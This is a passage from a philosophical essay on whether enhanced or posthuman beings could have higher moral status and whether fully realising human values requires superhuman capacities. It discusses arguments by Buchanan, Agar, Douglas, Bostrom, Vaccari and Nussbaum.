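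Buchanan answered that dogs are not accountable for reasons. We can train a dog, but we owe a person reasons and may coerce or blame them only under certain conditions. If having this capacity changes so much about how we should treat a being, it is hard to see how having more of it could make a comparable difference. In his reply to critics, *Genetic Enhancement, Post-persons, and Moral Status* (2012), DeGrazia grants that Buchanan makes a decent case about dogs. Children are a harder case for Buchanan, because they become accountable gradually. But a blurred boundary can still separate two different kinds of being, and Buchanan accepts that there may be borderline cases.

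In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, Terrill (2021) goes further than DeGrazia and argues that the respect model implies that supra-persons rank above us in moral status. On this argument, beings with sophisticated cognitive capacities have full moral status, those with rudimentary ones have partial status, and those with neither have none. Supra-persons would have sophisticated capacities, and Terrill infers that ordinary people's would then count as rudimentary, so our status would fall from full to partial.

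That inference works only if "sophisticated" means something like "close to the best around". If it means meeting a fixed standard, such as being able to give and respond to reasons, no one's capacities become rudimentary when cleverer beings arrive. Buchanan has good grounds for using a fixed standard, since on his view a person's status depends on what that person can do. Terrill also defines post-persons as having a higher status than ordinary persons, so the argument can't by itself show that any enhanced being would be a post-person.

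DeGrazia tentatively prefers the interests model, which avoids the problem by denying that there are levels of status. On this model, supra-persons could not outrank humans, but accepting it also means giving up the belief that humans rank above animals.

### Agar's case for higher status and against creating it

Agar offers an explanation for why nobody can describe a status above personhood. If a status depends on a cognitive capacity, he argues, then anyone who really understood that capacity would have it. For example, someone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result in logic, can work through the key steps of its proof. Similarly, a human who really understood the reasoning that set supra-persons apart could do some of it, and so would be a supra-person, though perhaps not a very capable one. We should therefore expect to be unable to describe the higher status,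 whether or not it exists.

McMahan's examples give some reason to doubt this. He describes two capacities that might raise a being's status, and he doesn't need to have either one to do so. Agar could say that such descriptions don't amount to real understanding. But Buchanan asked only for an account of what a higher threshold would be like, and a partial description might be enough.

Agar's positive argument is inductive. Practical reasoning, like mathematics, has no upper limit, whereas a person could in principle have perfect knowledge of English by knowing everything its speakers collectively know. The small range of minds and things we can observe already includes three levels of moral status. Rocks have none, sentient animals have some, and persons have more. Agar argues that it would be surprising if the endless range above us contained no further level. He accepts that we may not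 see where that level lies, but thinks we should defer to sincere beings who reason better than we do, just as mathematics students defer to better mathematicians.

Agar admits that three cases are a small basis for an induction. They may also support less than he concludes. Animals have experiences, unlike rocks, and on the view he is discussing, persons can reason about what to do, unlike sheep. Each step up in status comes with a new kind of capacity, so the pattern gives us reason to expect another step if a new kind appears, but not much reason to expect one if beings merely reason better. Deferring to supra-persons is also risky, because they would be judging their own status. Even sincere people are often biased in their own favour, and supra-persons might be too.

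From the possibility of higher status, Agar goes on to argue that it would be wrong to create supra-persons. His premises are roughly these.

1. If supra-persons existed, morality would probably permit the sacrifice of ordinary people in many more situations than it does now.
2. Ordinary people would probably not receive enough in return to make up for this.
3. Nobody has an obligation to create supra-persons.

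Agar assumes that superhuman beings would always treat us exactly as we deserve, but still thinks that we should avoid creating them.

In support of premise 1, Agar distinguishes supreme emergencies, in which a sacrifice prevents enormous harm, from supreme opportunities, in which it brings a great benefit. We allow lethal medical experiments on rhesus monkeys but not on persons, however useful the results would be. Agar suggests that persons have this protection only because no being involved has a higher status, so they would lose it once supra-persons existed. The rival explanation is that the capacity for practical reason protects persons, who would still have that capacity after supra-persons arrived. Agar prefers the first explanation because, wherever we find a gap in status, sacrificing the lower being to benefit the higher one seems permissible, as when we feed carrots to rabbits.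 But carrots and monkeys lack the capacity for practical reason, so these cases can't show that the rival explanation is wrong.

Agar again uses monkeys to support premise 2. We use them in research on Parkinson's disease, but we would not consider giving a monkey the resulting treatment until every human patient had received it. Douglas (2012) replies in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* that humans often mistreat animals, whereas Agar's supra-persons never mistreat anyone, so the right comparison is with a world where humans treat animals only in justified ways. Whether animals would be worse off there than in a world without humans depends on how much compensation morality requires, which Agar doesn't discuss.

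Douglas also denies that uncompensated harm would make it wrong to create supra-persons. He imagines a world with all the present animals but no persons, and an observer who could create persons there. Their arrival would make the animals' lives worse, but many of the persons would have rich and fulfilling lives, and it isn't clear that creating them would be wrong. The good in supra-persons' lives might likewise outweigh the harm to us. If supra-persons were created by enhancing existing people, the enhancement would also benefit those people, provided they remained the same individuals.

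People who stand to lose may not find this very persuasive. Fabiano (2024), in *Persons vs. supra-persons and the undermining of individual interests*, holds that we have reason to avoid an outcome that makes our own lives worse, whatever it adds to the value of the world. That reason is compatible with Douglas's. It shows why ordinary people could reasonably object to supra-persons even if creating them would make the world better, but it doesn't show that creating them would be wrong.

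Opponents of enhancement argue that it could create beings of higher status, and that this would harm everyone else by reducing their immunity to being permissibly harmed. Buchanan defends enhancement by questioning both claims. In earlier work, Douglas argued that this defence fails. He replied to the opponents instead that, even if ordinary people lost some immunity, the overall distribution of immunity across beings need not become worse.

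To illustrate this reply with numbers like McMahan's, suppose that ten people are each immune to sacrifice unless it would save 1,000 lives. Five of them become supra-persons with a threshold of 2,000, and the threshold for the other five drops to 900. The total rises from 10,000 to 14,500, so someone who cares about the total will consider the change an improvement, while someone who cares most about the least protected will consider it a loss.

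### Gaining more and counting for more

Enhanced beings would not have higher moral status than us under the interests model, but equal status would not guarantee equal treatment. If four people and a dog are in a sinking lifeboat that can hold only four, most people would throw the dog overboard. Under the interests model, this can be justified because each person would lose more by dying. Douglas points out that enhanced beings might have more and stronger interests than ours, and we would then owe them more for the same reason.

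Carl Shulman and Bostrom, writing about digital minds, name two ways in which a being's claims could exceed ours. A super-beneficiary gains far more welfare than a human from the same resources. A super-patient has a higher moral status, so its interests count for more even when they are no greater than a human's. If the same electricity would give a human one unit of welfare and a super-beneficiary fifty, anyone who wants to maximise total welfare will give it to the super-beneficiary. They will also choose a super-patient that gains only one unit over a human if each of its units counts fifty times as much as a human's.

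Super-beneficiaries and super-patients have different claims when the same amount of welfare is at stake. Suppose a human and another being have equally bad headaches, and the only painkiller available would help either of them equally. The other being has a stronger claim to it if it is a super-patient, but not if it is only a super-beneficiary.

A super-beneficiary could be a simple mind that needs few resources and feels very intense pleasure. Its capacity to enjoy life might make it posthuman in Bostrom's sense, but it would not satisfy people who want some being to understand the universe.

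### Which kind of superiority the necessity claim needs

The necessity claim requires beings whose capacities exceed human ones in the ways that some human value demands. If people want someone to hold a complete theory of the universe, a physicist with superhuman intelligence would be enough, even if it were miserable and had the same moral status as everyone else. Better lives matter only where they are part of what people value. For example, if people want the universe to contain joys that no human brain could produce, some being must be able to feel those joys and actually feel them. Higher moral status does not add to what a being can understand, make or feel.

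If Agar is right, the existence of supra-persons, beings with a higher moral status than ours, could make it permissible to sacrifice ordinary people for their benefit, and some human values might be lost along with those people. Someone who accepted his whole argument could conclude that the full realisation of human values requires beings whom it would be wrong to create. But that follows only if the capacities needed to realise those values also bring higher status. On Buchanan's view they never do. If personhood is a weak threshold, whether they do depends on which capacities are needed and how far they must exceed ours.

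## The argument that human values reach beyond human capacities

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) argues that people who have never imagined being anything other than human may well value things that only a superhuman being could have. He takes the core value of transhumanism to be exploring the posthuman realm, meaning the ways of living, thinking and feeling that our biology closes to us. In his view, we have reason to care about the goods found there because they may be among our own values, although we haven't yet understood them. His 2008 paper on wanting to be posthuman adds evidence from what people already seek.

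### Lewis's theory of value

Bostrom borrows his theory of value from the philosopher David Lewis. In *Dispositional theories of value* (2009, first published in 1989), Lewis says that a thing of the appropriate category is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. This is only a schema, because it leaves open what valuing is, which things belong to the right category, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. Bostrom fills in the gaps by saying that X is a value for you if and only if you would want to want X if you were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking about it as clearly as possible.

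The phrase "want to want" distinguishes values from mere cravings. If a smoker wants a cigarette and wishes he didn't, he desires smoking but doesn't value it.

On this theory, a person's values depend on their current dispositions, but the person may be unaware of those values. In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, Vaccari discusses Agar's example of a man who likes music but can't follow Bach's Mass in B Minor. The Mass may still be among his musical values, because he would enjoy it if he were acquainted with it. At present he doesn't want to hear it, and he may not even want to want to hear it.

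Bostrom extends this from Bach to art, feelings and relationships that no human brain could take in. If you would want to want them once you were perfectly acquainted with them, your present dispositions already make them values for you. Someone who favours human beings over posthumans would then have no reason to insist that people stay as they are. Bostrom says the right way to favour human beings is to help them realise their ideals, some of which may lie beyond what our present biology allows.

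In his reply to the exchange of letters *Human vs. Posthuman* (Hughes, Bostrom and Moreno, 2007), Agar argues that this misreads Lewis. He says Lewis wanted to explain the values we currently have, not those we might acquire after a frontal lobotomy, decades of heroin addiction or a radical enhancement of the intellect. Agar's example is a drunk woman who wants to drive home. If she vividly imagined doing it, she would notice the danger, so driving home drunk isn't among her values. But she has to imagine driving with her own reflexes, because how well a perfect being could drive drunk is irrelevant. Agar thinks that what posthumans would enjoy is likewise irrelevant to human musical values.

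The example shows that the imagined situation must keep some facts about the person fixed, but it doesn't settle which ones. If a man born without a sense of smell would love the smell of rain as soon as he could smell it, it seems natural to say that he was always disposed to love it and only lacked the means of finding out. In another of Agar's cases, posthumans with a highly developed sense of smell find the scent of dog excrement a fine pleasure. If humans who acquired that sense of smell came to share the pleasure, they would have gained a new liking as well as new information, and the new liking would be no evidence of what they valued before.

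Suppose a person could become acquainted with X only by gaining superhuman capacities. If they gained those capacities, kept their present dispositions to want things, and then wanted to want X, X would be a value for them now. If gaining the capacities also changed their dispositions, their wanting to want X would show only that X is a value for a being with the new dispositions. Bostrom's argument requires that people would want to want at least some posthuman goods without such a change in their dispositions. Nobody knows whether they would, because nobody has ever raised a person's capacities that far.

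### Whether anyone could be fully acquainted with such lives

Some philosophers define a person's good in much the same way, as what she would want if she were fully informed. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, finds it appealing that someone's good should depend on something in herself. He adds that we can ask what a fully informed person would want even though nobody expects to be fully informed. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. Although these theories are about well-being rather than value, they appeal, as Lewis's does, to an imagined adviser who knows the options thoroughly, so many of the same difficulties arise.

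It may be impossible for one person to know all the options in this way. Rosati (1995) asks whether we can evaluate possible lives other than from within the standpoints of those lives. If we can't, the adviser has to occupy each standpoint in turn. A devout monk sees his life through his faith, and a contented atheist can't see it that way while remaining one. If the adviser lives as the monk first, her memories will affect how she experiences the atheist's life, and the reverse order might lead her to a different verdict. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she can't compare them. Living a hundred lives of 80 years each would also take her 8,000 years.

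An adviser who could hold all this in mind at once would be superhuman. This doesn't support the necessity claim, even though it ties our ordinary values to a superhuman being, because Lewis's theory requires only a truth about what such an adviser would want. The adviser need not exist, just as a vase can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. If no such adviser is possible, there may be no truth about what it would want, and we can't use the theory to decide whether posthuman goods are values for us.

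A superhuman adviser might also be a poor judge of what matters to an ordinary person. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations these theories idealise away "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do. People treasure a reunion partly because they have missed each other and their time together is limited. An adviser with perfect recall and no prospect of dying might find reunions dull, but that would hardly show that they don't matter to us. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition from which desire-based theories of well-being start, that the ends by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to her own.

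According to *Against Utilitarianism*, a discussion of Sobel's paper on the forum LessWrong, typical defenders of these theories think that the adviser's response is what makes something valuable. They therefore have to explain why the responses of such a strange adviser should count for us. The strangeness would matter less if the adviser only detected values that were there anyway, as a better thermometer detects the temperature.

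The philosopher Peter Railton proposes that something is good for me if my fully informed self, considering my actual situation, would want me to want it, whatever that self would want for itself. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that what the informed self could reasonably want me to want depends on what information it could reliably convey to me. If so, a superhuman adviser couldn't reasonably want me to want a kind of music it couldn't explain to me. It could perhaps want me to want better hearing, which I can understand, and leave me to discover the music afterwards. Bostrom can accept that much, because partial acquaintance is often enough to learn what we value and his argument doesn't require anyone to have surveyed every possible life.

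### The size of the space of possible lives

Chimpanzees can't grasp human ambitions, human philosophy or the complexity of human societies. Bostrom suggests that we may be equally unable to understand posthumans, and that the way we live is only a minute part of what physics permits. He compares our limits to our inability to visualise a 200-dimensional sphere, or to read every book in the Library of Congress and remember it all. He doesn't assume that posthumans would have concepts that no finite sentence in our language could express.

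Humans can work around limits like these. Mathematicians prove theorems about 200-dimensional spheres without picturing them, and a group of readers can cover a library too large for any one of them to read. But seeing a 200-dimensional sphere might be wonderful, and no amount of cooperation would give any human that experience.

Bostrom also describes a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, lakes, forests and the sea stretching to the horizon. Bostrom argues that, even before exploring it, the tribe can reasonably suppose that so large a territory contains resources of enormous value. The story supports his conclusion better than our own situation does, because the sage has seen the land, it contains the sort of thing villagers know how to use, and they would arrive with the same needs they had at home. Nobody has seen the posthuman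 realm, and people would change in the process of entering it.

The 2008 paper states the argument more abstractly. SH is the space of ways of being that are available to someone with human capacities, and SP is the space available to someone with posthuman capacities. SP is enormously larger, because a longer life can take more courses and a greater mind can think more thoughts. Bostrom asks why anyone should suppose, except from lack of imagination, that SH contains all the most valuable ways of being.

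To see what we can infer from the number of possible lives, suppose there are 10,000, humans can reach 100 of them, and the value of each is drawn independently at random from the same distribution. If no two lives tie, each is equally likely to be the best. The best life therefore has a 99% chance (9,900/10,000) of being outside human reach, whatever the distribution.

How much better the best of all 10,000 lives is than the best of the 100 human lives depends on how values are distributed. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best human life has an average value of 100/101, or about 0.99, and the best of all 10,000 has an average value of about 0.9999. Going beyond the human range would then gain almost nothing. But if a few lives are worth vastly more than the rest, so that the chance of a life exceeding a value v falls in proportion to 1/v², the best of all 10,000 is typically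 about ten times as valuable as the best human life.

Both results assume that human and posthuman lives come from the same distribution. That assumption may be false, because human tastes developed among human beings and may suit human lives much better than lives picked at random. Agar argues in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* that many of the experiences and achievements that matter most to us depend on our having human-level capacities. For example, we care about Jane Austen's fiction because of what we learn from it about human beings. Similarly, although there are far more possible chemical compounds than foods, someone who swallowed compounds at random would be unlikely to find one better than bread.

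Suppose that a share q of the lives outside human reach suit human tastes, and that those lives are as good on average as human ones while the others are worth nothing to us. There are then 100 candidates for the best life within human reach and about 9,900q outside it, so the chance that the best lies outside is roughly 99q/(1 + 99q). That chance is 0.99 if every outside life suits us (q = 1), about 0.5 if one in a hundred does, and about 0.01 if one in ten thousand does.

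A defender of Bostrom could reply that people wouldn't pick posthuman lives at random. They would presumably start with lives that keep what they love and add to it, such as more healthy years with the same friends or a better ear for the same music. For lives like these, q might be close to 1. This is a good reply, but it depends on what we know about human tastes, not on how large the space of posthuman lives is.

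The argument from size also applies to posthumans themselves, so it never identifies a level of ability that would be enough.

### What people already want

Bostrom calls his view a conservative extension of traditional values, because people already behave as if they valued health and intelligence very highly. Economists can estimate the "value of a statistical life" from the extra pay that people demand for dangerous jobs, and one review of studies put the median for American workers at about 7 million dollars. If 10,000 workers each want 700 dollars more for an added 1 in 10,000 risk of death, they receive a total of 7 million dollars for a risk that kills one of them on average.

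People's statements about long lives are less consistent. In one survey, only 27 percent of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, but when later asked whether living that long would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking, alcohol or stress, 64 percent said it would. Bostrom suspects that people answer idle questions with culturally approved attitudes, and that their behaviour is a better guide to their values. The survey shows that stated wishes are unstable, but it is weaker evidence that people want very long lives, because the 64 percent figure also records what people said rather than what they did.

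Bostrom's better evidence comes from very old people. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, 40.8 percent would not give up any time in their current health for a shorter life in excellent health. Another 27.8 percent would give up at most one month in twelve. If frail people of that age want to go on living, it is hard to argue that a healthy 90-year-old would be better off without another year. Bostrom admits that an irrational fear of death might distort such judgements. Preferences about one more year are also limited evidence about the value of living for several centuries, but critics still have to say at what age more healthy life would stop being worth having.

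Bostrom observes that intelligent and talented people seem at least as eager to improve their abilities as others are. A little more musical ability doesn't seem to mean less to a fine musician than to a poor one, whereas a hundred dollars means far less to a millionaire than to a pauper. He finds it implausible that improvements should be rewarding all the way to the top of the human range and worthless just above it. He acknowledges that his evidence is anecdotal, and that the desire may explain the talent, since people who want a skill unusually strongly may be the ones who work to acquire it.

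The value of improvements could decline gradually above the human range, even if it doesn't suddenly disappear there. Agar, whom Blackford quotes on this, thinks enhancement is generally good but people can have too much of it. A person can also want more of something without feeling her values are unfulfilled. A cellist might gladly accept a better ear and still think she has got everything she hoped for from music.

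### Growing up and choosing to change

Bostrom compares becoming posthuman to growing up. Adults think and feel very differently from infants, and they lose some abilities, such as learning a new language without an accent. Yet nobody thinks it bad for a child to grow up. He argues that if people normally developed into posthumans, we would see stopping at the human stage as a misfortune.

The comparison makes it easier to believe that an enormous change can be good for the person who goes through it. The point about normal development is less persuasive, because people tend to treat whatever usually happens as the standard. If humans usually lost interest in music at 40, someone who still loved it at 50 might seem immature.

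It is also doubtful that growing up realises a child's values. A five-year-old may value dinosaurs, bedtime stories and winning at cards, but as she grows up she mostly comes to value other things instead. Bostrom's example is romantic love, which young children can't understand, and he suggests that we may be like children in relation to posthuman emotions. But if a child learned exactly what romance involves and kept her present dispositions, she might well find it disgusting. Her happiness in love twenty years later is evidence that growing up was good for her, but much weaker evidence that she valued romance at five. This difference matters because the necessity claim is about what humans value.

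The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it gives us knowledge that we can get only by having it, and also changes the standards by which we evaluate it. Having a first child is an example. Suppose a woman rates a quiet life at 9 and family life at 3, and suspects that having a child would reverse the two numbers. She should stay childless by her present standards but have the child by her later ones. She has to decide which standards to use, and she can't be sure what the later ones will be.

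Enhancement raises the same problem. According to Blackford, Jonathan Glover suggested in 1984 that humans might eventually reach a limit in their understanding of the universe, and that our descendants might be thankful if we had boosted human cognition beforehand. If they were, they would be judging by standards that the enhancement had helped to shape. Descendants without the enhancement might be just as thankful that we had left human cognition alone.

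Blackford points out that people make transformative choices all the time. Someone who wants to become a doctor has met doctors and has some idea of how medicine will change her. Blackford borrows a distinction from the philosopher Agnes Callard between aspiration, which has a definite goal of this kind, and adventure, as when a young American travels around Europe to "find herself". Radical enhancement would be an adventure, because nobody has undergone it yet and so there are no role models. Blackford therefore favours moderate enhancements first, with pauses to assess the results, and Bostrom also recommends careful, incremental exploration.

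Small steps let people see a little way ahead, but those who set out might still dislike where the steps lead. If each of 100 steps preserved 99 percent of what a person valued at the step before, no single step would seem alarming, but only about 37 percent of the original values would remain at the end.

None of this shows that human values lie within human reach. Paul's problem is about how to choose, and something could be a value for us even if we could not recognise it beforehand.

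### Vaccari's critique

According to Vaccari, nobody has given a good reason to believe that posthumanity would be better than humanity. He thinks reasons must be intelligible to the people who are supposed to act on them. Someone who has never tried kite-surfing can have reasons to try it, for example that it is safe and she likes flying. But posthumanity would result from countless choices by people with different values, and nobody can calculate whether the outcome would be good, so he concludes that it is an unknown, which "by definition cannot be a reason".

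Vaccari also doubts that greater capacities reliably lead to better lives. He takes the example of Cynthia from a book by Buchanan and three co-authors. Her great empathy could make her a kind social worker, but she uses it to sell nonexistent properties to vulnerable retired people.

His most fundamental objection is to Bostrom's picture of a single space of ways of being, in which posthumans can reach a larger region than humans can. Different species might have different worlds, none wider or better than the others. Gills, wings and eyes that see the whole electromagnetic spectrum would each take us outside the human region, and Bostrom's picture gives us no reason to choose one over another.

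The best reply is that Bostrom claims less than Vaccari attributes to him. His thesis is that some posthuman lives, though not all, would be very good, and Cynthia is not a counterexample to that. He also does not have to predict how a whole civilisation would turn out, just as a doctor can know that a cure could be very good for a patient without predicting the future of society.

Unknowns can also give us reasons to act or hold back. Suppose it costs $1 to explore a cave that has a 10 percent chance of containing $50 and is otherwise empty. Exploring it is worth $4 on average after the cost. If there is also a separate 10 percent chance of losing $60, the average falls to −$2, and staying out is better. Such reasoning needs at least rough estimates of the chances, gains and losses. Nobody has these for most of the posthuman realm, so Vaccari's objection still has force against appeals to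 goods we can't imagine. It has much less force against appeals to longer health or better memory, which people understand well enough to want.

Vaccari also argues that the values behind transhumanism belong to particular cultures, and he cites Ryuichi Ida's observation that Asian cultures shaped by Buddhist and Confucian philosophy tend not to share them. Bostrom can allow for this, since he claims only that becoming posthuman could be good for most people. The necessity claim, however, is about human values in general, so its defenders have to show either that everyone would value the goods in question on full reflection, or that it is enough if some people would.

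### From "could be very good" to "necessary"

Bostrom describes his argument as defeasible, meaning that new information or better reasoning could overturn it. He sets aside whether becoming posthuman is feasible, what it would cost and how it would affect society. He also points out that, on a theory like Lewis's, becoming posthuman might not be valuable even if everyone judged it desirable, because nobody now judges it under ideal conditions.

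*Transhumanist Values* uses the phrase "full realization" for the core transhumanist value, not for human values as a whole. Bostrom says that fully realising this value would ideally require everybody to have the opportunity to become posthuman. His reasons include fairness, solidarity and the prospect that more people would explore more of the posthuman realm. This requirement concerns access, and it doesn't imply that the values of people who decline the opportunity remain unfulfilled.

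He comes closest to the necessity claim in his 2007 letter, where he writes that we have some values "whose full realization would require that we possess posthuman capacities". One argument from this statement to the necessity claim has three premises.

1. Some great goods are open only to beings with superhuman capacities.
2. Humans would value these goods under ideal conditions, so they are already human values.
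3. The full realisation of human values includes every great good of this kind.

Most of Bostrom's analogies and evidence support premises 1 and 2, mainly by showing that they may be true. He doesn't argue for premise 3, which turns "could be very good" into "necessary". A woman might spend a happy life playing folk songs and never hear Bach, whom she would have loved. She would have missed something, but it is not clear that her values would have gone unrealised in any way that should trouble her. Premise 3 would also leave posthumans short of full realisation if still greater beings had access to further goods of this kind.

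Bostrom's main example in the letter is health, a good people can already imagine. Many people greatly value staying in excellent health over becoming ill and dying, but human bodies make it impossible to realise this value fully. Agar had given eliminating horrible diseases as an example of a universal value. Bostrom replies that avoiding cancer is still desirable at seventy, and that without lethal diseases life expectancy would rise to about a thousand years.

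The example of health supports humans becoming posthuman rather than giving way to other beings, because someone who values her own health can't get it from healthy successors. It is also hard to say how much health would count as full realisation. If people want to stay well until about 85, better medicine could give them that without a superhuman healthspan. If they want never to die, even posthumans will fall short. With a life expectancy of a thousand years and a constant risk of fatal accidents, about 37 percent of people would reach 1,000 and fewer than 1 percent would reach 5,000. Health therefore supports the necessity claim only if full realisation requires a healthy life far longer than any human now has but still within reach of posthumans.

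A complete theory of the universe is a better example for the necessity claim than health is. Bostrom suggests that our brains may limit which scientific and philosophical truths we can discover. He thinks this could explain why philosophers have found no generally accepted answers to many of the big traditional questions. But some of those questions may have no answer, or may need more time. Physics is also incomplete, but we would expect that at this stage whether humans will finish it in 500 years or never.

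## The argument that human values belong to human lives

Bostrom treats human limits mainly as obstacles to what people value. Many philosophers have thought that the limits are part of what makes things worth valuing, or that people are entitled to care about human lives without comparing them with anything greater. If they are right, either ordinary humans can realise human values by themselves or nobody else's success would count as realising them.

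### Developing human nature

According to Thomas Hurka's narrow perfectionism, the good is to develop to a high degree the capacities central to human nature. Mogensen quotes Hurka's definition of that nature as "whatever properties are essential to humans and conditioned on their being living things". The second half of the definition excludes trivial properties such as being identical to oneself, which is true even of a stone and so doesn't depend on being alive.

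Excellence of this kind is different from well-being. In the *Iliad*, Achilles can have a short life with glory or a long, contented one at home, and Mogensen reads this as a choice between two separate goods. Excellence also seems to have no opposite, unlike pleasure, whose opposite is pain, because nobody can develop a capacity to less than zero.

On this theory, ordinary humans can fully realise human values almost by definition. The standard comes from what humans essentially are, so someone who reasons and acts as well as a human can has fully realised the good. A superhuman being would be developing a different nature, so its success would not complete ours.

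Narrow perfectionism faces a problem when human nature changes. In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, a traveller to the year 802,701 meets the Eloi, small and simple-minded descendants of humanity. He supposes that people used their intelligence to make life safe and easy, and that their descendants then lost the strength and intelligence they no longer needed. The Eloi don't fail to develop their nature, because their nature now includes so few abilities. Mogensen points out that narrow perfectionism therefore seems to imply that losing all our higher faculties through natural selection would not be regrettable, which is hard to believe.

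Suppose we could score reasoning, with each being's maximum set by its own nature. A human philosopher scores 18 out of 20, an Eloi 2 out of 2, and a lazy superhuman being 100 out of 200. If we rank them by the share of their own potential that they develop, the Eloi comes first with 1, the philosopher second with 0.9 and the superhuman being last with 0.5.

A perfectionist could fix the standard at present human nature. If the best human scores 20, the Eloi would score only 2, but the superhuman being would score 100. If the perfectionist ignores everything above 20, she has to explain why better reasoning stops adding value exactly where human ability ends. If she counts the higher scores, the best human falls far short of what is possible, and ordinary humans are no longer sufficient for the full realisation of human values.

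Bostrom uses the theory against its conservative defenders. He argues that if the human good is to develop and exercise our rational nature, as Aristotle's followers have said, then it would be good for us to become posthumans with greater powers of reason and more time to use them. His argument works if human nature is rationality in general, but not if it is a specifically human sort of rationality that depends on a human body and lifespan. We probably can't use biology to decide which description is correct, since it is doubtful that species have essential properties of the kind Hurka needs.

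One can also ask why human nature should set the standard at all. Buchanan, whom Blackford quotes, observes that we can judge human nature to be a mixture of good and bad, so we seem to have a standard somewhat independent of it. If cruelty is natural to humans and still bad, then reasoning can't be good merely because it is natural to humans.

### Clovers, farmers and people

A second objection doesn't need a complete theory of human nature. It would not be good for a clover to become a rhododendron, or for a fly to start living like a raven. A gardener might prefer the rhododendron, but a thriving clover is doing just as well as a thriving rhododendron. Perhaps people, too, can flourish only within their own way of life, with its network of beliefs, relationships, roles and projects, and it makes no sense to call a life outside it better or worse for them. If so, becoming posthuman would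 not be good for us, even though being posthuman might be good for posthumans.

Bostrom raises this objection himself and replies that plants have interests only in the sense that a clock "needs" winding. We know what the clock needs because it has a function. A person has interests in a literal sense, and they depend partly on what she is interested in, or would be interested in under certain conditions.

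He adds that a person's present roles don't determine which roles she should keep. A farmer ought to look after her crops while she is a farmer, but it doesn't follow that she ought to remain one. Similarly, humans have a reason to sleep because they need to, but that isn't a reason to refuse a change that would end the need.

Some commitments give people a reason to stay as they are. In another of Bostrom's examples, Mr Bloggs is so devoted to his wife that he would never go against her deepest wishes, one of which is that he not become posthuman. Bostrom accepts that becoming posthuman might be bad for Mr Bloggs. He regards this as a special case, because most people could still keep their commitments if they had greater capacities, often better than before.

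This reply defeats the comparison with plants, because a clover values nothing, whereas people value many things outside their own way of life, such as the welfare of whales. But some values make sense only within a way of life. A man who wants to be a good godfather needs a child who takes years to grow up and a family that wants his help. Superhuman beings without childhoods or families could not achieve what he wants. The objection therefore holds for some human values but not for all of them.

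### Agar on what radical enhancement would cost

Agar's objection concerns the experiences that people would lose. In *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he accepts moderate enhancement, which improves our abilities to levels within or close to the present human range. He rejects radical enhancement, which takes them to levels that "greatly exceed what is currently possible for human beings". Blackford reports that Agar's benchmarks are Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's sprinting and the longevity of Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122. Genetic changes that let an ordinary runner match an elite athlete would be moderate enhancement, but changes that let someone run like a cheetah would be radical.

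Agar calls his view species-relativism. He holds that members of one species can rightly value experiences that have no value for members of another, so posthuman lives might be excellent for posthumans and still be a bad exchange for us. People who became posthuman would lose touch with experiences they now have good reason to value.

For example, suppose a woman trains for a year and finishes a marathon in just under four hours. Part of what she values is that she kept going through the last few miles, when her legs hurt. If her legs could run at 60 miles an hour, she would finish in 26 minutes without that struggle. If she only wanted to get from one place to another, faster legs would always be better, and a car would do just as well. But the slower race may be worth more to her as an experience of running.

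Bostrom has two answers to worries of this kind. The first is that greater powers needn't spoil simple pleasures, since people who learn to appreciate Schoenberg's difficult music can still enjoy folk songs. The second is that posthumans could take on harder challenges if the old ones became too easy. The first answer is weaker than it looks, because Schoenberg's admirers have ordinary human ears and memories. Someone who could hold a thousand melodies in mind at once might find a folk song as dull as a single repeated note. The second answer is better, because a runner with much stronger legs could enter a much longer race, and the last miles might hurt just as much.

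Another reply is that the necessity claim doesn't require everyone to change. In 1929 the scientist J. D. Bernal predicted that humanity might split in two, with one section "developing a fully balanced humanity, the other groping unsteadily beyond it", as Blackford quotes him. The first group could keep running marathons while the second worked on the theory of the universe. This split would not help a person who wanted to do both herself, and Agar's fears about the moral status of ordinary people give some reason to doubt that the two groups could live together safely. Still, Agar's argument about lost experiences shows at most that each of us might do better to remain human, not that humans can achieve everything they value.

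### Nussbaum and Odysseus

In "Transcending Humanity", an essay in her book *Love's Knowledge* (1990), Martha Nussbaum makes the stronger claim that some of the finest things in human life get their meaning from human limits, so a being without those limits could not have them. Her main example is the *Odyssey*. The goddess Calypso has kept Odysseus on her island for seven years, and offers to make him immortal and ageless if he stays. He admits that his wife Penelope is less beautiful than a goddess and that she will die, but he still chooses to go home to her across a dangerous sea.

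Nussbaum argues that Odysseus would lose more than his wife if he accepted Calypso's offer of immortality. Courage is a way of facing death and serious harm, so a life safe from both would have little room for it. Love between spouses, or between parents and children, would change if nobody needed anyone's care or could lose anyone. Athletic achievement depends on overcoming the limits of a body that tires. Nussbaum still wants people to excel, but within human life, for instance by becoming more perceptive and more generous, instead of aspiring to leave it behind.

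According to Porter's *Bioethics and Transhumanism* (2017), Susan Levin finds a similar outlook in ancient thought more widely. Levin argues that when Prometheus, whom transhumanists like to cite, stole fire for humanity, his gift was meant to help people thrive "as the kind of being we are". She also says that the ancients used ideals as guides that people could approach but never reach. Even someone who never acted unjustly would only have come as close to perfect justice as a human life can. If flourishing means coming that close, humans can flourish fully without becoming anything else.

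Prometheus is also a problem for Nussbaum's claim about courage. He can't die, but he defies Zeus even when Zeus has him chained to a rock and tortured, and most readers would call that brave.

Bostrom replies more generally that a posthuman, in his sense, "could be vulnerable, dependent, and limited". Courage requires having something to lose, and a longer life gives people more to lose. A woman with 900 healthy years ahead of her who runs into a burning house to save a child risks far more than a woman with 40. Posthumans could also achieve things, because achievement requires a task that is hard for the person doing it, whether or not it would be hard for a human.

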